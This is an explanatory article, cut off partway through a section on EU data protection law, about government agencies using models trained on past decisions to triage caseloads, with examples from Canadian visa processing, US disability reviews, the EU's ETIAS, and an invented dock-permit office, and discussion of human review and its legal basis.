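# Algorithms that predict agency decisions: sorting regulatory caseloads and the role of human review

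## What it means for an agency to predict its own decisions

Some government agencies train statistical models on their own past decisions and use the predictions to sort new cases, a process usually called triage. A decision-prediction model uses the details of an application to estimate how an agency official would decide it. When the model's confidence is high, the agency may adopt the predicted decision without human review. Otherwise, an official decides the case.

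In an invented case, Ana Ruiz wants to build a wooden dock in front of her cabin. State law permits docks that reach no more than 12 metres beyond the lake's ordinary high-water mark and do not interfere unreasonably with boats. In March she sends a form, a drawing and a fee to the state's shoreline office, which receives 40,000 applications a year and has nine officials to decide them. A clerk checks that the form is complete, and then the file waits eleven weeks. The official who finally reaches it studies the drawing, finds the cabin on a map of the lake, reads a note from a neighbour who doesn't object, and approves the dock on the standard conditions. The review takes her 25 minutes, though she has little doubt about the decision after the first two.

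Most of the office's files are routine cases like this one, in which hardly any official would hesitate over the result. The law does leave officials some discretion to weigh circumstances that no rule spells out, and they might decide either way on whether a dock in a narrow channel causes unreasonable interference. But these harder cases wait in the same queue as the routine ones. At 25 minutes a file, 40,000 files need about 16,700 hours, and nine officials have perhaps 13,500 between them.

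Suppose the office now builds a model. Its staff collect ten years of closed files and give each one a label, the decision the office recorded at the time. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit those labels as closely as possible. The model gives Ruiz's form a predicted probability of approval of 0.98. The office's threshold, the score at which a case changes route, is also 0.98, so her permit goes out the next morning over the director's printed signature. An application for a dock in the narrow channel scores 0.71 and goes to an official. Ruiz has received a default decision, the result a case gets when nothing sends it to an official for full review. A default can also be a partial approval or a postponement. For example, the office might grant the dock but not the boathouse, or put the file off until a spring survey.

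The attraction of deciding 60% of files by default is that the same nine people can spend about 50 minutes on each of the others. The risk depends on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match what officials do. If the model is well calibrated, officials would approve about 98 of every 100 applications that score 0.98. The other two are wrong defaults, meaning that an official would have decided them the other way on full review. If all 24,000 default permits scored exactly 0.98, the office would issue about 480 wrong ones a year.

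Real agencies have much the same motives. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, a federal body that studies agency procedure), Coglianese gives four reasons for using models: accuracy, capacity, speed and consistency. He also insists on comparing models with real officials, who get tired, anchor on the first number they see and have biases of their own. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, gives most weight to consistency. Bell considers keeping front-line staff consistent with agency policy and with one another the central internal problem of any bureaucracy, and agencies that decide claims in bulk had made much of the work routine long before they had models to help.

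### The official, the law and the lake

The shoreline office's model predicts what an official would decide. This is easily confused with, but different from, predicting what the law requires or what will happen on the lake if Ruiz builds, and a model can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose Ruiz's drawing shows the dock reaching 11 metres from the water's edge. The statute measures from the high-water mark, and because the lake is low this year, the water's edge is three metres out from that mark. The dock therefore reaches 14 metres under the statute, and the office must refuse it. But its officials have measured from the water's edge for as long as anyone there can remember, because that is what applicants draw, and the model's ten years of labels reflect this practice. The model correctly predicts that the officials would approve the dock, as all nine would, even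 though the law requires them to refuse it. The dock may also be harmless, if boats never pass that stretch of shore.

The office's own checks would probably miss this. An official who reviewed the file without knowing the model's prediction would also measure from the water's edge, so the check wouldn't count Ruiz's unlawful permit as a wrong default. Comparing a model with officials tests how well it predicts their decisions, so it can't detect a mistake they all share.

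An audit of one court's rulings gives some evidence of how often recorded decisions depart from the law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) includes an audit of 188 debt-collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgment, a ruling against someone who never answered the claim. In 4% of the cases, the auditors found defects that should have prevented judgment. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that called for amendment before judgment. A model trained on these decisions would learn to grant judgment in the seven or eight cases where the law barred it. The sample is small, comes from one overloaded court, and covers only claims that the court granted, so it cannot show wrongful refusals.

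Even the officials' decision is not a fully definite target for prediction, because officials can decide similar cases differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, the researchers fitted small decision trees, which are flowcharts, at most five questions deep, using facts such as age and earlier warrants. The trees reproduced between 75% and 100% of a magistrate's decisions, after the researchers had set aside the 2% to 33% of cases that no good tree could match. A model that always answered "refuse" would also do fairly well, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases. Similar defendants got the same outcome 76% of the time from the same magistrate, but only about 55% of the time from different magistrates.

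So each magistrate was fairly predictable, but the outcome still depended heavily on which one heard the case. A model trained on everyone's decisions together predicts a blend of them. If it gives a proposed dock a 0.6 chance of approval, that may mean that six officials in ten would approve it, or that every official could go either way. The Texas figures probably overstate this problem for routine cases, because Manchanda and colleagues left out the cases in which pretrial staff had already found a defendant eligible and the magistrate agreed without a hearing. A triage system would pick those cases first. They also examined a sample of the unmatched decisions. Every one was explained by a data error, by charges outside the county that the dataset lacked, or by a detail of the case that the magistrate mentioned and the database did not hold.

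Bail also gives an example of the other kind of forecast, which is about the world. A 2018 study of New York City by Kleinberg and others, which Manchanda and colleagues discuss, predicted whether released defendants would fail to appear in court, a fact about defendants that a model can predict better than judges do. Tax fraud, visa overstays and pollution are targets of the same type. By contrast, the model in Greenhill's *Machine Learning Predicts Which Rivers, Streams, and Wetlands the Clean Water Act Regulates* has 150,000 official rulings as its target.

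Some systems fall between predicting events in the world and predicting an agency's own decisions, because the agency partly brings about the events they predict. Prosecutors in the Mexican state of Zacatecas, short of staff and with a growing backlog, helped build a model that lists 300 open cases each week that are likely to close within six months. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Camacho Osnay and Hernández, 2026) reports that on past data about 74% of the listed cases did close in that time. Once prosecutors work from the list, a case may become more likely to close because it is listed. The randomised trial that could measure this effect was still to come when the paper was written.

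A legal test can also require a forecast. Bell points out that a licensing board has to judge whether an applicant will keep to professional standards. Ruiz's statute similarly requires a forecast about interference with boats. Coglianese argues that machine learning is well suited to estimating the facts on which legal decisions depend, and that seems right where someone later observes the fact. But often nobody does, so the file holds only an official's finding, and a model trained on such findings is again predicting what officials will decide.

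### Written rules and learned rules

The 12-metre limit is a written rule. Legislators drafted it, anyone can read it, and a computer can apply it with a single comparison. Older government "expert systems" relied entirely on rules that specialists wrote as if-then statements (ACUS 2020). A learned rule comes from training instead. It may combine hundreds or thousands of variables in ways that nobody chose, and even the model's engineers may be unable to explain a given result. The shoreline model might have learned that applications from one postcode tend to fail, and might use that pattern in its predictions, though no statute mentions postcodes.

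Written rules are crude. Bell's example is a 1960 federal rule that barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60 because of the risk of heart attacks, which grounded many pilots whose risk was lower than that of younger colleagues. A rule based on more facts can lead to fewer such mistakes. But under administrative law, agencies are supposed to judge people by criteria they have announced, and Bell worries that an agency cannot announce a correlation it doesn't know it is using.

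Many systems combine written rules with learned models. The shoreline office could use one written rule to return incomplete forms, another to send every application with a neighbour's objection to an official whatever its score, and the model for the rest. The 0.98 threshold is also a written rule, because a person chose it. Canada's visa triage mixes officers' rules with learned ones. The US disability programme has a written grid that turns age, education and physical capacity into a yes or no. Bell notes that it also has a model that moves likely awards up the queue for a judge to decide.

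### In, over and out of the loop

People who argue about such systems usually ask whether humans are in, over or out of the loop. An official is in the loop when she reviews or makes the decision in each case before it takes effect. Officials are over the loop when they set the rules, sample the results and can stop or change the system, but do not review each case. If no official does either, humans are out of the loop. The shoreline office has an official in the loop for the dock in the channel. For Ruiz's dock, its officials are over the loop if someone actually samples the permits and could switch the system off. Otherwise they are out of the loop, even if the office manual says they oversee it.

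Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace "human in the loop" to work on control systems in the 1950s, much of it on aiming missiles, and found the first clear use in print in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report. The loop was originally a feedback circuit, and the operator was an unreliable part of it. Birmingham and Taylor wrote in 1954 that the operator's task should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Monitoring for safety was a separate and secondary job. "Out of the loop" was already a catchphrase by 1963, when the manager of the Apollo programme remarked on it. "On the loop" came later, and by 2009 it was being used in drone warfare. Under a US Air Force plan quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*, people were expected to move from in the loop to on it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

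Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), a guide written mainly for companies, uses the term "over the loop." It first meant that a person could adjust the settings while the algorithm ran, like a driver who changes route on a satellite navigation system. In the 2020 edition, PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, kept the driver example but added a monitoring or supervisory role, with the power to take over when the model fails, and gave "on the loop" as another name. The supervisory meaning is the one that matters for an agency, because permit office staff don't adjust how the model scores a file while it is running.

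Definitions of "in the loop" differ on whether a person must act before a decision takes effect. Both Singaporean editions require an affirmative act by a person for every decision. The European Commission's expert group, in 2019 guidelines summarised by Anderson and Fort, asked only that a human be able to intervene in every decision cycle. An official who could open any file but opens none would meet the European definition but not the Singaporean one. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the phrase as an individual's involvement in a particular algorithmic decision. They call this definition problematic because it hides the many other ways people shape a system, but they keep it because regulators tend to think in those terms.

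### How many agencies do this

Nobody has a good count of decision-prediction models. The U.S. history starts in 2019, when researchers for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) searched public sources for machine learning at 142 federal agencies. They found that 64 agencies (45%) had at least planned to use it. They counted 157 uses in all, a third of which were fully deployed.

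Agencies now report their uses of AI each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies for 2025, up 69% in a year. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had changed what it reported and had made no major change in what it did. The total leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) agencies need not itemise every use of off-the-shelf commercial products.

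Very little federal AI use is triage. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tabulates 3,611 entries, of which 1,040 are in operation. Of the full list, 56 entries concern benefits processing and 150 concern service delivery, together under 6%. These two topics are the most likely to include models that sort applications, but they also include other systems, and agencies left the topic blank for many entries. The inventory has no category for systems that predict an agency's own decisions.

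It does have a category for "high-impact" uses, 445 of them, which must meet extra safeguards such as testing and a route of appeal. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this is "extremely narrow as a definition", and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. This matters for triage because an agency can say that a sorting model only determines which files an official reads first. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency would find it hard to give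 that reason for Ruiz's permit, because no official opened it.

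## Choosing which cases can be decided by default

Before the shoreline office trains a model, its director has to choose how much of the work to hand over to it. She can begin by splitting the decision into parts. A dock permit depends on who owns the shore, how long the dock is and whether it will get in the way of boats. A clerk can look up the owner in the land register, and a computer can check the length against the 12-metre limit. A model is more useful for the question about boats, because answering it takes judgement but the officials usually agree.

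Then she picks the default decision. Approval is the obvious choice for dock applications. Refusing by default would also save time, but a refused applicant can ask for reasons, and the fact that similar applications usually fail is a poor reason to give. The Canadian, American and European systems closest to this design all leave refusals to people.

Some files should go to an official whatever the model predicts. The director might hold back files on docks near the harbour mouth, where a mistake could sink a boat. She might also hold back those on floating saunas, because the office has decided only six, too few for a model to learn much from. She writes these exclusions by hand, and the computer applies them before the model scores any files.

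The director can put the files that the model doesn't settle in a single queue, or sort them further by score and send the doubtful ones to the most experienced official. The director also has to decide how much the officials may know about the sorting. An official who sees a score of 0.71 on a file knows how the model rated it before she reads it. Even without the score, if she knows that the easy files never reach her, she can infer that the model didn't find this one easy.

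### Four kinds of default

Agencies have built systems around at least four defaults, which differ in the consequences of a mistake and in how easily someone can correct it.

| Default | What happens without a full review | Example | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The applicant gets the permit | Canada's electronic travel authorisation | Someone holds a permit that an official would have refused |
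| Approve one element | The file passes one legal test, and an official decides the rest | Canada's visitor visas | The file passes a test that an official would have said it failed |
| Speed up | The claim moves ahead of others, and an official decides it | US Quick Disability Determinations | A weak claim gets early attention while others wait |
| Defer review | The person keeps a benefit for now | US continuing disability reviews | Payments continue to someone who no longer qualifies |

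Speeding up a case is the mildest use of a prediction. An official still makes the whole decision, so by a strict definition only the case's place in the queue is decided by default. An agency can reverse a deferral by holding the review later. If the software approves one element of a case, an official still acts at the end of the process but may never look at that element. A full approval is the hardest to reverse, especially once an applicant like Ruiz has built her dock.

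Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lists the tools it uses to process applications in *Uses of technology across the department*. Two of them can approve an entire application. One handles the electronic travel authorisation, which most visa-exempt visitors need before they fly, and the other handles a temporary scheme for people leaving Ukraine. Both use only rules that officers wrote. The tools that use machine-learned rules, for visitor visas, longer stays and spouses, approve only eligibility. IRCC doesn't point out this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice*, an OBA article for Ontario lawyers, describes approvals "without an officer ever opening the file", which fits the two tools with officer-written rules better than the machine-learned ones.

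### Canada's visitor visas

People from many countries need a temporary resident visa to visit Canada. An officer decides whether the applicant is eligible, which for a tourist depends largely on whether the officer believes the applicant will leave on time. The officer also decides whether the applicant is admissible, based on matters such as crime, security and health.

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) recounts earlier research by Molnar and Gill, who found that IRCC had been developing a system since 2014 to recommend acceptance or refusal. The system it launched in 2018 was narrower. Officials gave Nalbandian four reasons for starting with visitor visas: many of the decisions were simple, a refusal usually harmed the applicant less than in other programmes, the number of applications was rising, and there was plenty of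 structured data. Much of that data came from applications from China and India, which made up a third of the total in 2012 and 52% in 2018. Nalbandian adds that the stakes are not low for someone trying to reach a dying relative.

Suppose Mei Lin, an applicant in Chengdu, visited Vancouver four years ago, went home on time and now wants to go again. IRCC first checks her online application against its "officer rules". Staff at IRCC's Beijing office developed the original set from statistics, industry trends and past files, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of records that the government released on request. The rules flag possible problems, such as a criminal record, and files that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. Any application they flag goes straight to an officer for ordinary review.

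Lin's doesn't, so it moves on to the "model rules". Analysts produced these by giving statistical software the records and outcomes of past applications. The software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that consistently led to the same result. Together, these combinations form a decision tree in which each branch tests one fact. Each path through the tree ends in exactly one group, so it amounts to an if-then rule.

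The tree sorts applications into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest, including those of many returning travellers, and the system marks them as eligible without an officer's review. Lin's application is in this tier. Tier 2 holds applications of medium complexity, and Tier 3 holds the most complex. An officer decides eligibility for both in the usual way.

An officer then checks whether Lin is admissible and makes the final decision on her visa. Nalbandian found that IRCC tells officers not to reopen a Tier 1 applicant's eligibility unless something relevant turns up during the admissibility check or when they verify the passport. The officer therefore has the power to overturn the software's finding and an instruction not to go looking for reasons to. (A senior official is the decision-maker of record for these automated findings, and officers review a sample of them blind.)

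IRCC uses software to judge whether the easiest applicants will go home after their visit, while an officer still screens every file for crime and security. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a department to automate the background checks and leave the judgement to people. But officers judge whether visitors will go home over and over, so their past decisions are good training data. Those decisions are less help in spotting a rare security threat, where a wrong approval could also do far more damage.

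### Choosing a model that people can read

IRCC's analysts built hundreds of models before choosing one. An official who worked on the project told Nalbandian that a "black box" model, whose workings people can't follow, had performed only slightly better than one they could follow. Nalbandian reports no figure for the difference.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the method in 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares that review and the department's impact assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The Council's reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency but also recommended trying random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, which are usually harder to interpret. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Nalbandian points out that the Canadian government was in effect assessing itself,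 since the reviewers were part of it.

According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy staff, migration officers and data analysts all examine the tree's rules before the department uses them. The department keeps the rules from the public to prevent fraud, and Das and colleagues found that visa officers don't see them either. A readable model still helps the agency, because a lawyer can object to a particular rule before it approves anyone. It is much less useful to an applicant who wants to know why her file went to Tier 3.

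### From two countries to all of them

In January 2022 the department updated its models for China and India and added a third for the rest of the world. IRCC (2022) announced that the system had by then helped sort more than a million applications, and that officers could assess routine files 87% faster. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for Parliament that May, specifies that the 87% refers to assessing eligibility. Lin's file may still wait for the admissibility check, so she won't necessarily get her visa 87% faster. The briefing also puts the department's spending on advanced analytics at about $15 million over five years, mostly for salaries, hardware and software.

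The extension weakened one of the original reasons for the project. IRCC had started with China and India because each supplied so many similar files. The third model has to cover applicants from every other country, including those that send few. Officers can still catch unusual cases, but only if the written rules or the tree flag them as unusual.

Other programmes have since adopted the design. A tool for spouses already in Canada began in 2021, followed in October 2022 by one for visitors extending their stay and in May 2024 by two for spouses overseas. By November 2025 the Open Government Portal, where Canadian departments publish their impact assessments, also listed an eligibility model for students extending their permits.

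IRCC set out its current position in its *Question Period Note* (2026), a February briefing for the immigration minister, Lena Diab, to use in Parliament. According to the note, all three visitor visa models sort incoming files and approve eligibility for some straightforward ones. No IRCC tool can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it.

The note is less consistent about machine learning. It distinguishes "routine automation", which follows rules that people set up, from "intelligent automation", which uses AI "for learning and decision-making", and states that "IRCC does not use intelligent automation." But in the next point, the department lists "predictive analytics for application triage" among the AI technologies it uses. The note later describes a fraud-detection tool that "uses AI (ML/AA)", meaning machine learning and advanced analytics.

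The department's other statements don't confirm the denial. In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, it answered "Yes" for the visitor visa system in a column headed "Uses Artificial Intelligence?" Its public explanation of the tools says machine learning generates some of the rules. More recently, the department told the reporter for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that its tools were "primarily rules-based".

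Separating the model's training from its use reconciles most of this. Software learned the rules from old decisions, people approved them, and the system now applies them as fixed if-then statements. IRCC says that the system never adopts new rules by itself. On that reading, the system isn't learning when it handles Lin's file. But the rules still don't fit the note's description of routine automation, because people didn't set them up. A member of Parliament who heard only that IRCC uses no intelligent automation would misunderstand where a Tier 1 approval comes from.

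### Two uses of a score in US disability benefits

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses predictions about disability when someone claims a benefit and again years later, when it checks whether they still qualify. Neither prediction takes a benefit away.

Quick Disability Determinations uses a predictive model to identify new claims from people who are very likely to get the benefit and whose medical evidence staff can probably obtain and verify quickly. These claims go to an examiner ahead of the ordinary queue. Under federal regulations, an examiner who can't make a fully favourable decision on the quick route sends the claim back to the ordinary one, so the quick route can't end in a refusal.

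SSA publishes little about the model. The federal data catalogue has an entry called SSA's *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)*, which the agency last changed in May 2026, but the data are not public. SSA says they could give "an unfair advantage" to anyone who obtained them. If claimants knew which phrases moved a claim forward, some would use them. IRCC keeps its visa rules secret for a similar reason.

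Moving one person up a queue moves others back, though the average wait can still fall. Suppose an examiner has a claim that needs eight hours of work and, behind it, one that needs two. If she takes them in order, she finishes them after eight and ten hours, an average of nine. If she takes the short one first, she finishes them after two and ten, an average of six, but the person with the longer claim waits two hours more. Quick Disability Determinations reorders claims in this way on a large scale, moving up the people whose cases are easiest to prove, who may not be the ones who need the money soonest.

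SSA uses its other score in continuing disability reviews, the legally required periodic checks on whether people receiving disability benefits still meet the medical criteria. Depending on the score, a person due for review gets either a questionnaire by mail or a full medical review. The agency told Congress in 2012 that the main variables were the person's age, time on the disability rolls, type of impairment and number of earlier full medical reviews. SSA re-estimates the models from time to time.

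The questionnaire usually goes to people whose statistical profiles indicate a low probability that a full review would find medical improvement. SSA employees sometimes call them "LOWs" (SSA, 2026). The form asks about their health and recent treatment, any education or training, and attempts to work. If the answers raise no concern, SSA postpones the full review and the benefit continues. Otherwise, it can order the review.

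This arrangement is more than thirty years old. In *New Continuing Disability Review Process Could Be Enhanced* (1994), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the process when it was new and found that people's own answers, combined with other information SSA held, seemed reliable for deciding when to do a full review. By 2003, according to GAO, SSA generally gave full reviews to people whose profiles showed a relatively high likelihood of improvement.

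Mistakes in disability reviews affect different people than mistakes in visa decisions. If the model wrongly gives someone a low score, she keeps a benefit that a full review might have ended, and the public pays for it until the next review. If it wrongly gives her a high score, she has to go through a full review that finds no improvement. NTD's *Social Security Takes Full Control of Medical Disability Reviews to Speed Benefits* (2026) reports that the short form typically takes one to three months, while a full review can take six months or longer. Most people keep receiving payments during a full review, but they have to gather medical records and live with the possibility of losing their income.

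In March 2026 SSA announced that it would move the medical reviews from state offices, which had handled them for decades, to a federal unit called Disability Case Review (*Social Security Administration Brings Medical Continuing Disability Reviews In-House*). The agency wants state staff to spend their time on new claims and appeals. The number of new claims awaiting a first decision reached a record of more than 1.26 million in June 2024 and was still about 831,000 in February 2026.

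The takeover changes who does a full review. SSA chooses between a questionnaire and a full review before that, and its January 2026 manual still bases the choice on profiling. But the takeover may make the models less accurate, because their records of past reviews come largely from state examiners. If the federal unit is stricter or more lenient than those examiners were, scores based on their findings will be wrong until SSA re-estimates the models on newer findings.

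### A default written into law

The European Union has written a default into law for its planned European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). People who can visit without a visa, such as British and American tourists, will fill in an online form and pay €20 before travelling to any of 30 European countries. Under the regulation adopted in 2018, the central system must automatically issue the authorisation if its checks produce no "hit".

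*Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes those checks. Software compares each application with several databases, a watchlist of people of interest, and "risk indicators", which are combinations of characteristics that the authorities associate with a security, migration or health risk. If there is a hit, officials in a member state review the application by hand and approve or refuse it. The regulation forbids them to refuse an application automatically because of a risk-indicator hit.

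The European Commission told Which? that getting a European visa waiver should take most people minutes (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). It could take up to 14 days if officials need more information, or 30 if they want an interview.

This design doesn't require a model trained on officials' decisions, because it relies on database matches, which are records about a person, and risk indicators, which are guesses about what a type of traveller might do. The agency that runs the EU's border databases has said that ETIAS may later use AI, though how is still unclear. The routing resembles Canada's, except that Lin gets her shortcut because her file matches a rule that past approvals support, while an ETIAS applicant gets one because nothing counts against her. A new kind of fraud will therefore pass through ETIAS until an official writes an indicator for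 it. Canada's rules offer some protection because a fraudulent file must at least resemble a successful one, though a skilled fraudster would try to produce such a file.

The indicators also determine whose cases are not decided by default. A fundamental rights board that advises on ETIAS has warned against using nationality or city of residence, because these can stand in for race or ethnic origin. It gives the example of a traveller from Detroit. A rule based on that city would mostly affect Black Americans, even if the system never recorded anyone's race.

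ETIAS is not yet in operation as of December 2026, and the EU has set no launch date. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the launch was delayed indefinitely. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, found in mid-October that there was still no date and that a 2026 launch was unlikely. The EU has promised several months' notice before the launch. The delay comes from a separate system of fingerprint and face checks at the border, which must work fully before ETIAS can start. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reports that Frontex, the EU's border agency, and a travel industry association have found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers.

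### Can a system that only approves hurt anyone?

Agencies often defend these systems by pointing out that the software can't refuse an application. Lin gets her answer sooner, and an officer decides the case of an applicant in Tier 3, as before. Das and colleagues found that IRCC relied partly on this argument when it rated the visa system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. The argument has merit, because a wrong approval of Lin's eligibility doesn't hurt her, and only a person who has reviewed the file can wrongly refuse an applicant.

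But it assumes that the people outside the default are treated as they were before, and that depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. The shoreline office could spend 50 minutes on each of its 16,000 remaining files, or it could keep reviews at 25 minutes and cut its staff from nine officials to five, which would not help applicants with harder cases. IRCC says its tools let officers concentrate on complex cases. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary resident application. If that is right, little of the saved time has gone into longer reviews.

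Waiting itself harms applicants. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums, about 5% of which fell into groups specific to visitor visas. In one post, a pregnant woman whose parents' visas IRCC had refused was deciding whether to apply again before the birth. Others mentioned weddings and job offers with deadlines. These writers would have little reason to accept a rating of "little to no impact." The posts can't show that triage caused the delays, because the writers couldn't know which tier they had been in. People who post about visas online are also more likely than other applicants to have had trouble getting one.

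Triage also changes the mix of files that officials see. Suppose that shoreline officials would approve 90% of 40,000 applications and refuse the other 4,000. The model issues 24,000 permits by default, including 480 that officials would have refused. The other 3,520 applications that officials would refuse are among the remaining 16,000, so the refusal rate in that pile is 22%, up from 10% when officials saw everything. This change is not unfair in itself, but an official who now refuses about one file in five, and no longer sees the ordinary ones, may come to expect problems and start to find them in applications that she would once have approved.

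A reviewer may also infer something about a file from the fact that it was sent to her. This can happen in the Canadian system even though officers don't see its rules or analysis. They are instructed not to revisit eligibility once it has been approved, so they must know which files have that approval. When a file lacks it, they can infer that neither the officer rules nor the tree classified the file as simple. Meurrens Law suggests that an officer who knows the tier might be "implicitly swayed", and Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once the system has flagged it as high-risk.

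IRCC responds to this concern by teaching officers that a missing automatic approval doesn't mean they should refuse, according to the February 2026 note. The department also says that officers approve most of the applications that its tool for visitors extending their stay doesn't approve. Both points are reassuring, but neither shows that the training works, because officers could have become somewhat harsher and still approved a majority. The department's blind reviews provide better evidence. In them, officers approve nearly all of the Tier 1 files that they receive without the automatic approval, so a missing approval doesn't lead them to refuse a strong application. However, the concern is about borderline applications, which the blind reviews don't include.

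The shoreline office could test this by giving copies of a few hundred borderline files to two officials. One would know that the model had not approved them, and the other would believe that they came from an unsorted queue. The officials would swap roles halfway through, in case one was stricter. If they refused more files when they knew about the model's decision, that knowledge would be affecting their own decisions. The office could also make the missing approval less informative by mixing some default cases back into the pile. If it sent officials 2,400 of the 24,000 default cases without marking them, the model would have approved about one in eight of the files they reviewed.

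Yameena Ansari, another lawyer who spoke to New Canadian Media, said there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records applicants can obtain don't plainly show whether automated sorting played a part. Some people are also unlikely to reach Tier 1. IRCC's own example of a routine file is an application from someone it has approved to visit within the past ten years. First-time visitors don't fit that description, and neither do people whom an officer wrongly refused in the past.

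An agency may also use an approve-only tool alongside one that flags suspicious applications. Since 2023 IRCC has used its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, the fraud-detection tool in the ministerial note, to find patterns in confirmed cases of abuse and pick out new applications that may need more checks. This tool can't refuse anyone either, and IRCC says it doesn't share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide applications. Still, an honest applicant whose file fits a pattern may face extra checks because of a prediction.

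Finally, automatic approvals can harm people other than the applicant. If the shoreline model approves a dock that any official would have refused, the owner has no reason to complain, but someone in a boat might hit it in the dark. A promise never to refuse applications automatically doesn't protect boaters or neighbours from such mistakes.

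## Checking what the law requires of a human decision-maker

The shoreline director has settled on approval as the default and listed the files that always go to an official. Her lawyer now has to find out whether the law allows the office to issue permits this way. The state's shoreline act dates from 1974 and doesn't mention computers. It lets the director issue a dock permit if she finds that the dock meets the length limit and won't interfere unreasonably with boats, and it lets her delegate that power to her officials.

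### May a machine make the decision?

Suppose a neighbour sues over Ruiz's permit and asks who found that her dock would leave room for boats. The director can answer that she made that finding when she approved the model and set the threshold at 0.98. The neighbour's lawyer will reply that the director had never heard of Ruiz's dock then, and that the act lets her delegate findings to officials, not to software. Either side might win. If the neighbour wins, every other default permit could be challenged on the same ground, so the office would do better to ask the legislature first.

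Canada's Parliament dealt with the question in 2015 by adding section 186.1 to its immigration act. Justice Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) now lets the immigration minister, and officers using any system the minister gives them, use an automated system "to make a decision or determination". The word "determination" is useful to IRCC because Mei Lin's Tier 1 approval settles only her eligibility and is not yet a decision on her visa.

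Section 186.1 covers any kind of decision, including refusals and matters of judgement. IRCC's February briefing for the immigration minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), relies on this section for the department's authority and includes the promise that no tool will refuse anyone. That promise is only policy, and a later minister could drop it without amending the section. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), an immigration firm, wants Parliament to legislate standards for automated decision support, with independent audits and public findings.

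In Germany, by contrast, § 35a of the administrative procedure act, as printed in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is a choice between lawful results. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met, as when an examiner grades an essay, and courts review such judgements only in part. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* contains one such provision, which lets Bavaria's regional broadcaster send out licence-fee notices by machine, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

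If German law applied to the shoreline office, a computer could check the 12-metre limit but could not issue the permit, because officials have some discretion over docks. This would rule out most of the cases in which a decision-prediction model would be useful, since where the law leaves no discretion, a programmer can usually write the rule down and there is nothing to predict. The German position is still reasonable, because a legislature that grants discretion presumably wants someone to look at the case. Even if officials approved the last thousand similar docks, they might see something unusual in the next one. This argument is weaker when an official makes up her mind after two minutes, because she isn't exercising much discretion either.

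German tax law comes closer to triage. Ludwigs and Velling trace § 35a to the same reform of tax procedure, which took effect on 1 January 2017. The tax code lets tax offices assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Officials must examine the returns that risk-management software flags and a random sample of the rest, and they may examine any other return they choose. The tax authorities must also check regularly that the software still works. Taxpayers can send a return to an official themselves by explaining anything unusual in a free-text box on the form. If the director's lawyer has to draft an amendment to the shoreline act, this is a better model than section 186.1, which permits automation but provides none of these ways for a case to reach an official.

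### When a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, having an official sign every decision may not be enough to satisfy the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

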